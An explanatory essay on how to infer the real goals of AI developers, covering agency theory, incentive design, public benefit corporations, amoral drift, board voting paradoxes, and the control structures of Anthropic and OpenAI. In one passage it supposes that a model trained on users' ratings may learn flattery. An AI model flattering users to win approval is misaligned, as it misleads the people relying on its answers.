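# Inferring the real goals of organisations that build and deploy AI, and deciding whose goals they are

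## Why an organisation's goals can differ from its mission

Inferring an organisation's goals means working out what it pursues from what it does, as well as from what its leaders say. Economists and sociologists have done this for hospitals, charities, public agencies and ordinary firms, and the same methods apply to companies that build artificial intelligence. Many of these companies publish a mission, typically that the technology should benefit humanity, but they also have investors who want a return, staff who hold shares, and executives who want to protect their wealth and reputations.

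Such a mission is hard for an auditor to check, because the executives say that the company works for humanity and would say so even if it didn't.

The usual approach compares an organisation's *stated mission* with its *revealed objective*. The stated mission is the purpose it declares in its charter, filings or public statements. The revealed objective is the goal that best explains its actual choices, given the options it had. The two can differ without anyone lying, and a good deal of theory explains how.

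### Other people's money

In 1776 Adam Smith observed that company directors, who manage other people's money, will not watch over it as anxiously as they would their own. Jensen and Meckling (1976) turned this observation into a model in *Theory of the Firm*. In their model, one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to do something and hands over some of the decisions. The *agency problem* is that, if each looks after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal, and monitoring the agent takes time and money.

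Their main case is a manager who once owned the whole firm. A sole owner may spend the firm's money on a handsome office, gifts to charity or "a larger than optimal computer to play with", but every dollar is the owner's own. The owner then sells shares and stays on as manager, keeping a fraction α of the firm. The manager can still spend the firm's money on a *private benefit*, which is something of value that goes to the manager personally, such as power, prestige or gains on an outside investment. Each dollar spent this way costs the manager only α × $1.

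If a manager owns 5% of a firm, each dollar the firm spends on the manager's private benefit costs the manager 5 cents and the other owners 95 cents. Suppose the firm could spend a dollar on a prestige project that the manager values at 30 cents. A sole owner who valued it the same way would refuse, because it would cost them the whole dollar, but the manager goes ahead because it costs only 5 cents. The manager and the other owners are then 70 cents worse off in total.

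Principals can pay to monitor the agent, and the agent can pay to offer guarantees, which economists call bonding. Jensen and Meckling define agency costs as the sum of the cost of monitoring, the cost of bonding and whatever loss remains after both. They also prove that, in a simple version of the model with no monitoring, investors who foresee how the manager will behave pay less for their shares, so the manager bears the whole fall in the firm's value.

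Investors can protect themselves by negotiating a discount before the company starts work. The people whom a mission names as beneficiaries, such as humanity as a whole, do not negotiate one, and they mostly cannot monitor the managers, dismiss them or withhold money from them. This makes them an unusually weak principal, if they are the principal at all.

Jensen and Meckling thought the most important conflict was probably over effort. A manager with a small stake in the firm has less reason to take on difficult, creative work, and may avoid it simply because it is too much trouble. An auditor should therefore look for neglected work as well as spending on luxuries, though neglect doesn't show up in spending records.

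Agency theory can count a manager's gifts to charity as a private benefit. Investors who care only about returns would similarly object that a founder is indulging a personal taste at their expense by spending more of the company's money on safety research than is profitable. Someone who judges the founder by the mission would consider the same spending part of the job. Agency theory can therefore identify a gap between agent and principal only after somebody has decided who the principal is.

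Jensen and Meckling argue that a firm is not an individual. Its behaviour is like that of a market, which has no intentions of its own, because it results from many people with conflicting aims reaching terms with one another. *Organizational Goals* (Kotlar, De Massis and colleagues, 2018) traces a similar view through fifty years of management research, in which the firm is a coalition of shareholders, managers and employees who bargain over its goals. "The company's goal" is therefore shorthand for a pattern in its decisions, and is useful as long as nobody takes it to mean that the company has a mind.

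### Official and operative goals

The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the standard terms for the gap between an organisation's mission and its conduct. *Official goals* are the general aims that an organisation puts in its charter, annual report and public statements. *Operative goals* are the ones its operating policies reflect. In *The Analysis of Goals in Complex Organizations* (1961), Perrow argued that anyone who wants to understand an organisation's behaviour has to examine its operative goals.

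He also proposed a way to get a first approximation of them. An organisation has to raise capital, win legitimacy, acquire skills and coordinate its work. Its technology and stage of growth determine which of these tasks matters most, and the most important task predicts who holds power. The distribution of power then sets the range of goals that the organisation can pursue. His main illustration was the voluntary general hospital. By the same reasoning, if an AI developer's most pressing need is money for computing, one would expect the people who can raise that money to have a large say, regardless of any commitments to humanity in its charter.

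Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, quotes Perrow's description of official goals as "purposely vague and general" and explains that they are attractive because they offend nobody. An operative goal makes enemies because it specifies where the money will come from and which other goals will go unfunded. "Benefit humanity" is an official goal, while "Delay the release by three months if the system fails this test, and accept the lost sales" would be an operative one.

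An organisation that needs wide support has reason to keep its mission statement vague whether or not its leaders are sincere, so the vagueness is not a sign of bad faith. An admirable mission statement is also very weak evidence of good faith, because a cynical company could easily adopt the same words.

Operative goals are harder to identify, but it is possible to study them. Manley (1972) tried to identify and rank the operative goals of a large, closely regulated firm with strong commitments to both profit and public service. He interviewed managers at every level, read company documents, including completed staff appraisals, and watched people at work. The appraisals were useful because they recorded what managers gave people credit for. Outsiders rarely get this kind of access, and even insiders have trouble identifying operative goals. Kotlar and colleagues concluded that the question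 of how to measure organisational goals remains largely unresolved.

### Paying for what can be counted

An organisation's goals can differ from its mission because its people want different things. They can also differ when all its leaders want to achieve the mission but reward something else.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied an agent with several tasks, some easier to measure than others. Their main example was the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. The model supports their concern, because when tasks compete for the agent's attention, rewarding the measurable one leads the agent to put less effort into the others.

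For an AI company, let the measurable task be raising revenue and let the other be making the system safe. Revenue arrives every month as a number. Safety is largely the absence of events that might not have happened anyway. In the simplest version of the model, where nobody can measure the safety work at all, the best bonus per unit of revenue work is

α = (B₁ − kB₂) / (1 + rσ²c)

Here α is the bonus rate and no longer an ownership share. B₁ is the value to the principal of one more unit of revenue work, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of safety work. Staff drop k units of safety work for each extra unit of revenue work. The denominator lowers the bonus rate when staff are more averse to risk (r), the revenue measure is noisier (σ²) or the burden of extra effort rises faster (c).

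Suppose revenue is perfectly measured, so the denominator is 1, and each extra unit of revenue work is worth $1 but displaces half a unit of safety work. If safety work is worth nothing to the principal, the right bonus is $1. If a unit of safety work is worth $1, the right bonus is 50 cents, and if it is worth $2, the right bonus is zero. Above $2, the right bonus is negative, which means the principal should penalise revenue work.

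The term k measures whether the same people do less of one job when they do more of the other. If product work makes safety work easier for the staff who do both, k is negative and the bonus should go up. If the product deadline takes up the week meant for testing, k is positive. Revenue may pay for safety research, but k does not measure that, and the revenue does not change how the bonus affects testing. An auditor can find out which case applies by looking at how the work is organised.

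Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that a flat salary can be the best contract even when the agent is indifferent to risk. This can happen when the whole job is worthless without the unmeasured task and the agent can shift effort freely between tasks. Any bonus for the measured task then leads the agent to put all their effort into it. On a flat salary, the agent still does a reasonable amount of work and is willing to divide it as asked. The result assumes that people do some work without a bonus, which seems fair for most professionals.

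Evidence from fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King gives the theory some support but does not prove it. Franchise owners, who benefit if their restaurant gains value over the years, kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of near-identical company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit incentive pay. The theory predicts this difference if the chains feared that salaried managers would chase this month's sales and neglect the long-term value of a business they did not own.

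Principals who care about a task they cannot measure can also restrict the activities that compete with it, or split the jobs so that some people do the measurable work with strong incentives and others do the rest on steadier pay. A company does neither if it gives every employee a large stake in its valuation and relies on those same employees to slow down when something looks unsafe.

Kerr describes this failure inside an American insurance company, which tried to measure how accurately its staff paid surgical claims by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Patients who got too little complained, but those who got too much generally kept quiet, so new staff soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Nobody in charge wanted to overpay, but the company had made the number of customers who raised no objection its *optimisation target*, the quantity that an organisation's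 decisions in fact push up.

Kerr suggests that in some of his other cases, the people who set the rewards were getting exactly what they wanted and only claimed to want something else. Hypocrisy of this kind can lead to the same conduct as folly, so conduct alone will not always show which one is present.

### A legal form with three interests in it

Founders can write a mission into a company's legal structure by forming a *public benefit corporation*. Under the Delaware Code's *Public benefit corporation defined* (2021), this is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' financial returns, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

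The duty to balance these interests does not specify how much weight each should get, so a board can say it is balancing them whether it gives the public benefit a great deal of weight or very little. In *Drakes Landing Associates L.P. vs Tilden Park Capital Management L.P* (2026), a dispute over such a company, a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery concluded that its directors do not have the ordinary duty to pursue only the highest price. The shareholders who sued lost because they had not alleged enough facts to overcome a legal protection that the statute gives directors. Section 365 of the Delaware Code also provides that directors owe no duty to a person merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit, so naming humanity in a company's certificate does not by itself give humanity a claim against the board.

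The legal form therefore permits directors to put the mission ahead of profit, but it doesn't show that they do, and there are reasons to expect pressure to put profit first. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales describe one such pressure, which they call amoral drift, in companies with many small shareholders. A bidder offers a high price for a company, planning to raise profits by dropping its scruples. Each shareholder might prefer that the company keep them, but no single holding decides the outcome, so nobody feels responsible and everybody sells. Directors who expect such a bid drop the scruples before it is made.

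The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) argues that closely held shares and unusual control structures don't protect AI companies from this, because staff and suppliers with a stake in future profits can push as hard as shareholders. Its main example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and pressure from employees and Microsoft brought him back. The episode shows that those groups had power, but it is weaker evidence about what they wanted, since employees may back a chief executive for reasons other than the value of their shares.

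Jensen and Meckling describe a manager who earns too little profit by the investors' standard. A company that drifts from its mission errs in the opposite direction, earning too much profit by the mission's standard, or at least earning it in the wrong way. An auditor who looks for only one of these problems will miss the other.

### The company and the system it trains

An organisation's goals can show in how its AI system behaves as well as in its business decisions. The *developer* is the company that trains an AI model, and the *deployer* is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a shop that runs a customer assistant on someone else's model. One company can be both. The developer can shape the system's behaviour through training, and the deployer can shape it through later tuning and instructions.

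The company and its model can therefore each have an optimisation target, and the two can differ. Executives who care only about profit could still train a scrupulously honest model, because customers will pay for one. Executives who care a great deal about users could train the model on users' ratings, which may reward flattery. The second case is like the insurance office, with software in place of the clerks. We therefore can't infer what a model's training rewards from how the company spends its money, or what the board wants from the model's good behaviour.

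Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies principal-agent theory to AI agents themselves, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. A user might instruct one to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform, without specifying which methods are off limits or when it must check back. Kolt finds familiar problems of hidden information, discretion and loyalty, but doubts that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and penalties will be enough. They may work poorly on software that makes decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. The user who instructs the agent, the deployer who tuned it and the developer who trained it could also each be considered its principal.

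All of this gives the auditor's work a natural order.

1. Choose whose goals are in question, because the same decision can be loyal to one principal and disloyal to another.
2. Work out what each candidate goal predicts, before looking at the results, so that a prediction can fail.
3. Estimate which goal best fits the choices that the organisation actually made.
4. Rule out other explanations, such as a shortage of money, a legal constraint or a plain mistake.
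5. Collect evidence at both levels, the company's decisions and the behaviour of its AI system, including evidence that the company did not choose to publish.
6. Judge how far that evidence favours one goal over another, by the same standard whether the answer flatters the company or not.

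## Deciding whose goals are being inferred

Asking whose goals a company pursues can mean asking whose values drive what it does, or whose values people should judge it by. The first is a question of fact and the second is a choice of standard, so answering one doesn't settle the other.

Advertising is an easy case for separating the factual question of why an organisation does something from the question of whether doing it is good. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) reports that the company's founders promised in a letter to keep advertising out of Claude, because revenue targets that include advertising increase the pressure to optimise for engagement. Suppose they keep the promise for ten years. They might do so because they dislike that pressure, or because they calculate that business customers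 pay more for a product without ads. Whichever explanation is correct, a shareholder may see the promise as a waste of money, a subscriber will probably be pleased, and somebody who can't afford a subscription might have preferred the ads.

### Four standards to judge by

The case for judging an organisation's goals by its charter is strongest for a nonprofit, because the directors owe their legal duties to its purposes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* records that one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 defended the decision by saying that the nonprofit mission "comes first". Elon Musk, an early funder who now owns a rival company, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had betrayed the same mission. The argument for using the charter is that the company chose the words, and people gave it money and labour partly because of them.

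But an auditor who uses the charter has to say which version, because charters change. OpenAI's certificate of incorporation committed it to seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit "when applicable", and the campaign page *OpenAI Report Card* complains that OpenAI has since dropped explicit references to safety from its mission.

Somebody also has to interpret the charter. Anthropic argues for founder control on the grounds that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters story republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026). They may be, but if their current judgement settles what the mission means, the mission is no longer a standard they can fail.

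The economist Milton Friedman is the best-known defender of the shareholder standard. He argued that an executive who spends profits on a social cause is in effect taxing the shareholders, and that setting the rules is the government's job. Ordinary corporate governance also tends to favour shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that stockholders elect and remove the directors, who are often paid partly in stock.

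Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales accept that companies should serve shareholders but reject the assumption that they want only money. They want companies to maximise shareholder welfare, which includes whatever else shareholders care about. They argue that governments cannot regulate every harm perfectly and that some harms are cheaper to avoid than to clean up. For example, not burning coal costs less than scrubbing its smoke out of the air. An ad-free Claude could therefore serve the same shareholders badly by Friedman's standard and well by Hart and Zingales's.

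Defenders of the stakeholder view want boards to consider customers, employees and the local community as well. The Business Roundtable, an association of American chief executives, endorsed it in 2019. For an AI company the obvious stakeholders are its users, who rely on a product they cannot inspect. The US Federal Trade Commission is applying something like a user standard as it investigates whether leading AI companies are putting consumers at risk. A user standard is weak because users sometimes want things that hurt others, such as help breaking into somebody's network.

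The public standard covers people who never use the product but would bear the consequences if it went badly wrong. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* comes close to this position, concluding that citizens who think AI poses serious threats should not leave the problem to private arrangements. The charter's wording often agrees with the public standard, because it names humanity as the beneficiary. The two conflict if the founders believe they serve humanity best by building the technology quickly and most people would rather they didn't.

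Whether a decision looks good or bad can depend on the standard used to judge it. Anthropic's founders say in their letter that they may move more slowly for safety even if it puts them at a competitive disadvantage. They give the example of a model they first held back from wide release because of its cyber capabilities. That decision looks good by the charter and the public standard. By Friedman's standard it looks like lost sales, unless it avoided a larger loss. It also meant that security professionals with an honest use for the model lost a tool. We can't infer from any of these judgments why Anthropic held the model back.

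### The firm as a bargain

Richard Cyert and James March argued in their classic *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that no particular person's or group's values drive a company. They describe the firm as a bargaining coalition like the one that Kotlar and colleagues trace, with suppliers and customers in it too. Each member has demands and will leave if the terms get bad enough.

The members bargain over those terms, some of which concern money and many of which concern policy. A researcher might join an AI company because it promises the safety team a share of its computing power, and an investor might join because it promises a product by spring. The bargaining produces a list of targets, such as a level of sales and a level of profit, rather than a single ranking of outcomes. The members can accept this list as long as the company meets each target well enough.

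Nobody checks that the targets are consistent, and often they aren't. Cyert and March thought that firms cope by giving different goals to different departments, accepting results that are good enough, and attending to goals one after another. A company might delay one model for safety testing in April, then rush out another in June because a rival has just launched. That behaviour is hard to explain by a single fixed objective, but it is normal in Cyert and March's theory.

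They also described organisational slack, which is whatever members receive beyond the minimum that would keep them in the coalition. Slack grows in good years, when a company can give the safety team the computers it wants and the sales team the launches it wants. In bad years, some members have to get less. An auditor can therefore learn more about the balance of power from cuts than from generous spending, and a rich AI company's safety budget is fairly weak evidence of that balance until money or computing power runs short.

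On this view, a company's revealed objective is a mixture of its members' goals, each weighted by how much damage that member could do by leaving. The weights measure bargaining power, not how many people hold a value or how sincerely they hold it.

### A board record that fits no director

A company's position can be a mixture of its members' positions without being an average that falls somewhere among them, as the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit showed.

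Suppose three directors must decide whether to release a model. They all agree that they should release it only if it is safe enough and the release is commercially urgent. They vote on each condition and then on the release.

| | Safe enough? | Commercially urgent? | Release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

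The board's views are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. The board holds by two votes to one that the model is safe enough, and by the same margin that the release is urgent. It agrees unanimously that these two conditions are enough to justify release, but then rejects the release by two votes to one. No director holds this combination of views, shown in the bottom row. This problem is called the *discursive dilemma*.

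The board had no hidden motive for holding back a model it had called safe and urgent. An outsider with only the minutes might suspect one, such as a fear of lawsuits or a secret deal with a rival.

The board could avoid the contradiction by voting only on the two conditions and letting those votes determine the decision. It would then release the model, although two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Or it could vote only on the release, and reject it without recording a reason. The same three directors, with the same opinions, would make opposite decisions depending on how the chair runs the meeting. It would therefore be a mistake to infer that a board using the first procedure cares more about revenue than one using the second.

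Could a cleverer procedure fix this? List and Pettit proved in 2002 that none can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions when the questions are logically connected in this way. The procedure would have to:

- work for any set of consistent individual opinions;
- give every member equal weight;
- settle each question purely from the members' opinions on that question, by the same rule every time;
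- always give the group a complete and consistent set of answers.

A real board has to give up at least one of these requirements. If it lets the chief executive decide, members' opinions no longer have equal weight. If it votes only on the conditions for release, it no longer settles the release question from members' opinions about the release itself.

A group that wants to stay consistent must sometimes adopt a judgement that most of its members reject, so its judgements are not simply the sum of theirs. In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit concluded from this that a well-organised group can count as an agent in its own right, meaning that it forms a picture of the world, has goals and acts on them fairly rationally. This doesn't require consciousness. Jensen and Meckling, who compared a firm to a market, would resist this conclusion. They could reply that anyone who knew every vote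 and the procedure could explain the outcome without mentioning a group agent. List and Pettit accept that the members' attitudes and the way the group is organised together determine everything it does, but they argue that a statement about what a board believes can't easily be translated into one about what any director believes.

This makes individual votes and the order of voting much more valuable to an auditor than a summary of the decision. It is also fair to criticise a board for an incoherent record even when every director has been coherent, because the board could change its procedure.

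### Amoral drift

The amoral drift that Hart and Zingales describe can also lead a group to act on values its members don't hold. An invented example illustrates this with numbers.

A company has a million shares worth $100 each. A bidder thinks they would be worth $110 if the company dropped its ethical limits, which would do $30 million of damage to outsiders, and offers $106 a share. Assume that a shareholder who refuses ends up with shares worth $100 each whether or not the bid succeeds. When shareholders feel responsible for harm to others, they count each dollar of it as a 50-cent loss to themselves.

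1. A sole owner would gain $6 million from the sale and feel the damage as a loss of $15 million, and so would refuse.
2. A shareholder with 100 shares gains $600 by selling. If there is one chance in 100,000 that this holding decides the outcome, the expected loss from feeling responsible is only $150. The shareholder sells.
3. Everybody else reasons the same way, so the bid succeeds and outsiders lose $30 million, although one owner with exactly the same values would have turned it down.
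4. Directors who want to keep their jobs can see this coming. They drop the scruples first, which leaves a bidder nothing to offer.
5. Many directors also believe that they have a legal duty to maximise the share price, so the drift can happen with no bidder in sight.

By the end, the company acts as if its owners cared only about money, and an auditor who inferred the owners' values from its conduct would be wrong about every owner.

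Hart and Zingales suggest that a founder could resist by writing the scruples into the charter, issuing shares with unequal votes, or installing a board that shareholders can't easily replace. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted measures of this kind, but these did nothing about the staff and suppliers that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* identifies as a concern. Both companies depended on a few employees with rare skills and a few suppliers of computing power, and had paid them partly in shares because young companies have little else to offer.

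Salaried employees usually want a stable employer, and suppliers who are owed money usually want their customer to survive. Shares change that, because the holder gains if a gamble pays off. The chapter calls an employee or supplier with a large stake in future profits a *superstakeholder*. Unhappy superstakeholders can stop the company working, whereas unhappy ordinary shareholders can sell their shares.

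A sale of OpenAI employees' shares that closed in February 2024 valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before. During the crisis of November 2023, outside investors were backing away from such sales and considering whether to value the shares at zero. Employees threatened to leave in large numbers, and Microsoft guaranteed all of them jobs. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

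The chapter presents this as speculation, and some evidence suggests a different explanation. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid", and that an independent review found a breakdown in trust. A dispute about honesty differs from one between mission and profit, even if money helps explain how it ended. One could test the superstakeholder theory by comparing employees who held many unsold shares with those who held few. If both groups threatened to resign at the same rate, the shares explain less than the chapter suggests.

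The proposed remedies face the measurement problem in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. A company could give staff more shares when it meets safety targets, but then whoever measures safety would control everyone's pay, and shares that vest in three years give staff little reason to prevent a danger that appears in twenty. A company could also issue low-interest debt that converts into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which would dilute the shares of everyone who had pushed them to do so. Somebody would have to write down beforehand what counts as abandoning the mission, which would be useful even without the debt.

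### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on November 18, 2026. *Anthropic makes stock market debut* (Revell, 2026) reports that the shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day at $111.50. The sale raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic now has the scattered public shareholders that Hart and Zingales's theory describes, but it has given them very little power.

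Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed in October to sell shares, describes five classes of stock. Only Classes A and N carry a claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | What they can decide |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors; the founders also hold some | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| F | One share, held by a company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes |
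| T | One share, held by the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | No vote, unless the law requires one |

The board has seven seats. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the founders fill three of them through the general vote. The Trust fills the other four, though one of its choices needs further approval. The 50.1% and the board majority are separate powers, so adding them together makes no sense.

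A hostile bidder could buy every Class A share and still fail to elect a single director. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that if most of the founders can't agree how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A shares. The share also lapses once fewer than three founders have remained at the company for 90 days. A hostile takeover therefore can't cause amoral drift as long as enough founders stay and most of them agree on how to vote.

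The Trust is harder to interpret. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, in which the trustees elected one of five directors at first and three later. They now elect four of seven. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. In October their chair was Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a health charity, and the others were a national security specialist, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat empty. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the trustees look like a body for good governance, not AI safety. Such trustees might step in over an accounting scandal but defer to the founders about a dangerous model, which affects whose goals we should infer.

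Accounts of what the Trust can do also differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) reports that the Trust can stop company decisions. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) points out that Anthropic explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, so they work mainly through the directors they choose and the advice they give. It is also unclear who would correct the trustees if they were too lax. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and some large, long-standing stockholders can sue them, but *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* notes that stockholders might well sue trustees who cost them money but are unlikely to sue trustees who allow something profitable and unsafe.

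Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Anthropic mentions no such power on the cover of the S-1 and limits the employees' votes to "certain limited matters", which Popular AI describes as specified protections. The pseudonymous loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, examined the charter that applied before the listing and found no clause that let other shareholders override the Trust. Converting the Trust's special share into ordinary stock required the Trust's consent. However, Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers, and it has not published the trust agreement. Mowshowitz's claim is plausible but unconfirmed, and the charter's list of matters on which employees vote would largely settle it.

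An empty board seat can matter as much as an override. When loops was writing, the Trust had the right to choose a majority of the board but had filled only three of its four seats, which left the board split three to three between the Trust's choices and the other directors. The charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who is also a founder, break ties.

Anthropic's conduct would mostly reveal the founders' goals, within whatever limits the Trust's directors enforce. Amodei runs the company, his sister and co-founder Daniela Amodei is its president and chairs the board, and the founders together decide the general vote. Before the offering, each founder had about 240 million Class A shares, or roughly 1.4% of the company, and all seven together held about 10%. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which could suggest that they are not motivated by money.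 Jensen and Meckling's model supports a less flattering reading, in which founders with half the votes and a tenth of the shares can pursue pet projects while paying very little of the cost. Neither reading is safe by itself. At the offer price, 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion, so each founder would still have about $4 billion after giving away 80%.

Anthropic's suppliers complicate this. Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom and Microsoft, which all sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity directly or through partners, bought non-voting shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Amazon and Google hold 14.6% and 13.4% of the stock. Anthropic has about $900 billion of long-term commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and the contracts give suppliers rights over financing and unpaid rent that their shares do not. These companies fit the description of superstakeholders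 almost exactly. But as Zinner says, having those rights doesn't show that anyone has used them to put pressure on Anthropic.

Outsiders would learn the most about whose goals prevail from disagreements, for example if the Trust removed a director whom the founders wanted to keep, or if Anthropic refused a supplier something valuable on safety grounds. While these groups agree, Anthropic's conduct fits the goals of the founders, the trustees and the suppliers about equally well.

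### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added for-profit subsidiaries to raise money. Under an agreement with state attorneys general in October 2025, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of a new for-profit public benefit corporation. On paper, the mission has a stronger position than at Anthropic because the controlling body is a charity with a legal duty to its purpose.

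However, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the for-profit's board. The other two are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who isn't on the for-profit's board. The critics who compiled the page think the overlap is a structural conflict of interest and the appointment only met the minimum. Their grades deserve some caution because they are campaigning against OpenAI's arrangements, but the count of directors is easy to check.

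There is a reasonable case for the overlap. A parent organisation often puts its own directors on a subsidiary's board so that it knows what the subsidiary is doing. The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 was remote from the staff and from Microsoft, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* suggests that it may have misjudged both for that reason. Nine directors who know the business and owe a duty to the mission might protect the mission better than nine outsiders.

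Because the same nine people sit on both boards, outsiders lose most of their chances to learn whether the Foundation's goals differ from the company's. Suppose the for-profit's board wants to release a model quickly and the Foundation ought to object. The nine might object sincerely, in private, and the product would arrive three months later with no recorded dispute. They might also never raise the matter, and outsiders couldn't tell the difference. A lack of open conflict between the Foundation and the company is therefore very weak evidence that their goals agree, and equally weak evidence that the Foundation has given up. Some of the nine also have stakes in businesses that deal with OpenAI, so the goals being inferred could also be their personal interests.

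The two directors who serve only the Foundation are the best source of information in this structure. The other nine can outvote them, but they can dissent, ask for reasons in writing or resign, and they owe no duty to the for-profit's investors.

Formal control has limits. Someone reading OpenAI's legal documents in 2023 would have concluded that the nonprofit board was in charge, yet most of the directors who dismissed Altman were on their way out within days. Cyert and March would have judged who had power by looking at who could leave without losing much.

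## Turning a mission into predictions that can fail

An auditor who knows who controls a company knows whose goals to look for, but still has to work out what those goals are. To do that, the auditor needs to predict things the company will probably do if it is pursuing its mission and probably won't do if it is pursuing something else. The auditor can get very few such predictions from a mission statement.

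### Three missions with one beneficiary

The mission of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, is to "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity". OpenAI's is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means roughly a system that can do most of the intellectual work people can. Anthropic's certificate of incorporation commits it to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity".

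*Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) finds these aspirations remarkably similar, although the companies have different legal forms. DeepMind, unlike the other two, belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation.

In their missions, Google DeepMind and Anthropic promise to build AI and to do it responsibly. OpenAI promises only an outcome, which a company could in principle pursue without building anything. Anthropic alone mentions the long term, which could justify disappointing today's users. But the missions don't define irresponsible conduct, and nobody can hold a company to "responsibly" without first deciding what that would be.

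### The word "safely"

An American nonprofit describes its mission on its annual tax return, and the IRS can use that description to judge whether the nonprofit still deserves its tax exemption. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects OpenAI's descriptions for 2016 to 2024.

| Tax year | Change in the mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | OpenAI wants to "help the world build safe AI technology", with no need to make a financial return, and to share its plans openly |
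| 2018 | The part about sharing plans openly disappears |
| 2020 | "Humanity as a whole" becomes "humanity" |
| 2021 | OpenAI now intends to "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself |
| 2022 | OpenAI adds "safely", so that its AI "safely benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | One sentence about benefiting all of humanity replaces everything else |

The return for 2024 became public in November 2025. In *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, first published in The Conversation, Ebrahim drew attention to the missing word. Ebrahim, who studies nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, sees the change as an explicit signal that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety.

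OpenAI's mission statement included the word "safely" for only two years, starting with the filing for 2022. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, wrongly reported for Fortune that the word had been in every filing before the one for 2024. The better complaint is that all those filings mentioned safe AI in some form and the current mission doesn't. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that it rephrased the mission but still planned to achieve it "primarily by attempting to build safe AGI".

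The deletion is weak evidence for Ebrahim's reading. OpenAI (2025) was already using the short version in public that May, so somebody may have copied it onto the form. Lawyers might also prefer a short mission whatever the company's goals, because it gives a regulator less to enforce. OpenAI dropped another phrase at the same time, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". An honest company would have deleted that too, because it was no longer believable after late 2024, when investors put in $6.6 billion on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI restructured.

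Ebrahim also lists conditions that OpenAI accepted when it restructured, and these are more useful than the mission for making predictions that can fail. A safety committee of the Foundation's board may be able to halt a release, and the for-profit's board must consider only the mission when it decides safety and security questions. Ebrahim objects that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it. That may be true, but halting a release is at least a specific event that could happen on a particular day.

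Anthropic has also changed the wording of its mission. In its 2021 certificate, it promised the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", which later versions replaced with humanity's long-term benefit (Willison, 2026). It is hard to think of a decision that one wording would permit and the other would forbid.

### Tying the mission to a cost

The mission "benefit humanity" is compatible with nearly anything an AI company might do. The company could say it released a model to help the people who use it, or withheld it to protect everybody from misuse. It could also say it set low prices to spread the benefits, or high prices to fund safety research.

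People at OpenAI have based opposite policies on much the same mission. In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman recalled that many people around the company once thought only a trusted few should have AI, and said OpenAI now wants to give everyone powerful tools. Both policies may have been sincere attempts to serve the mission, in which case the mission didn't determine either of them.

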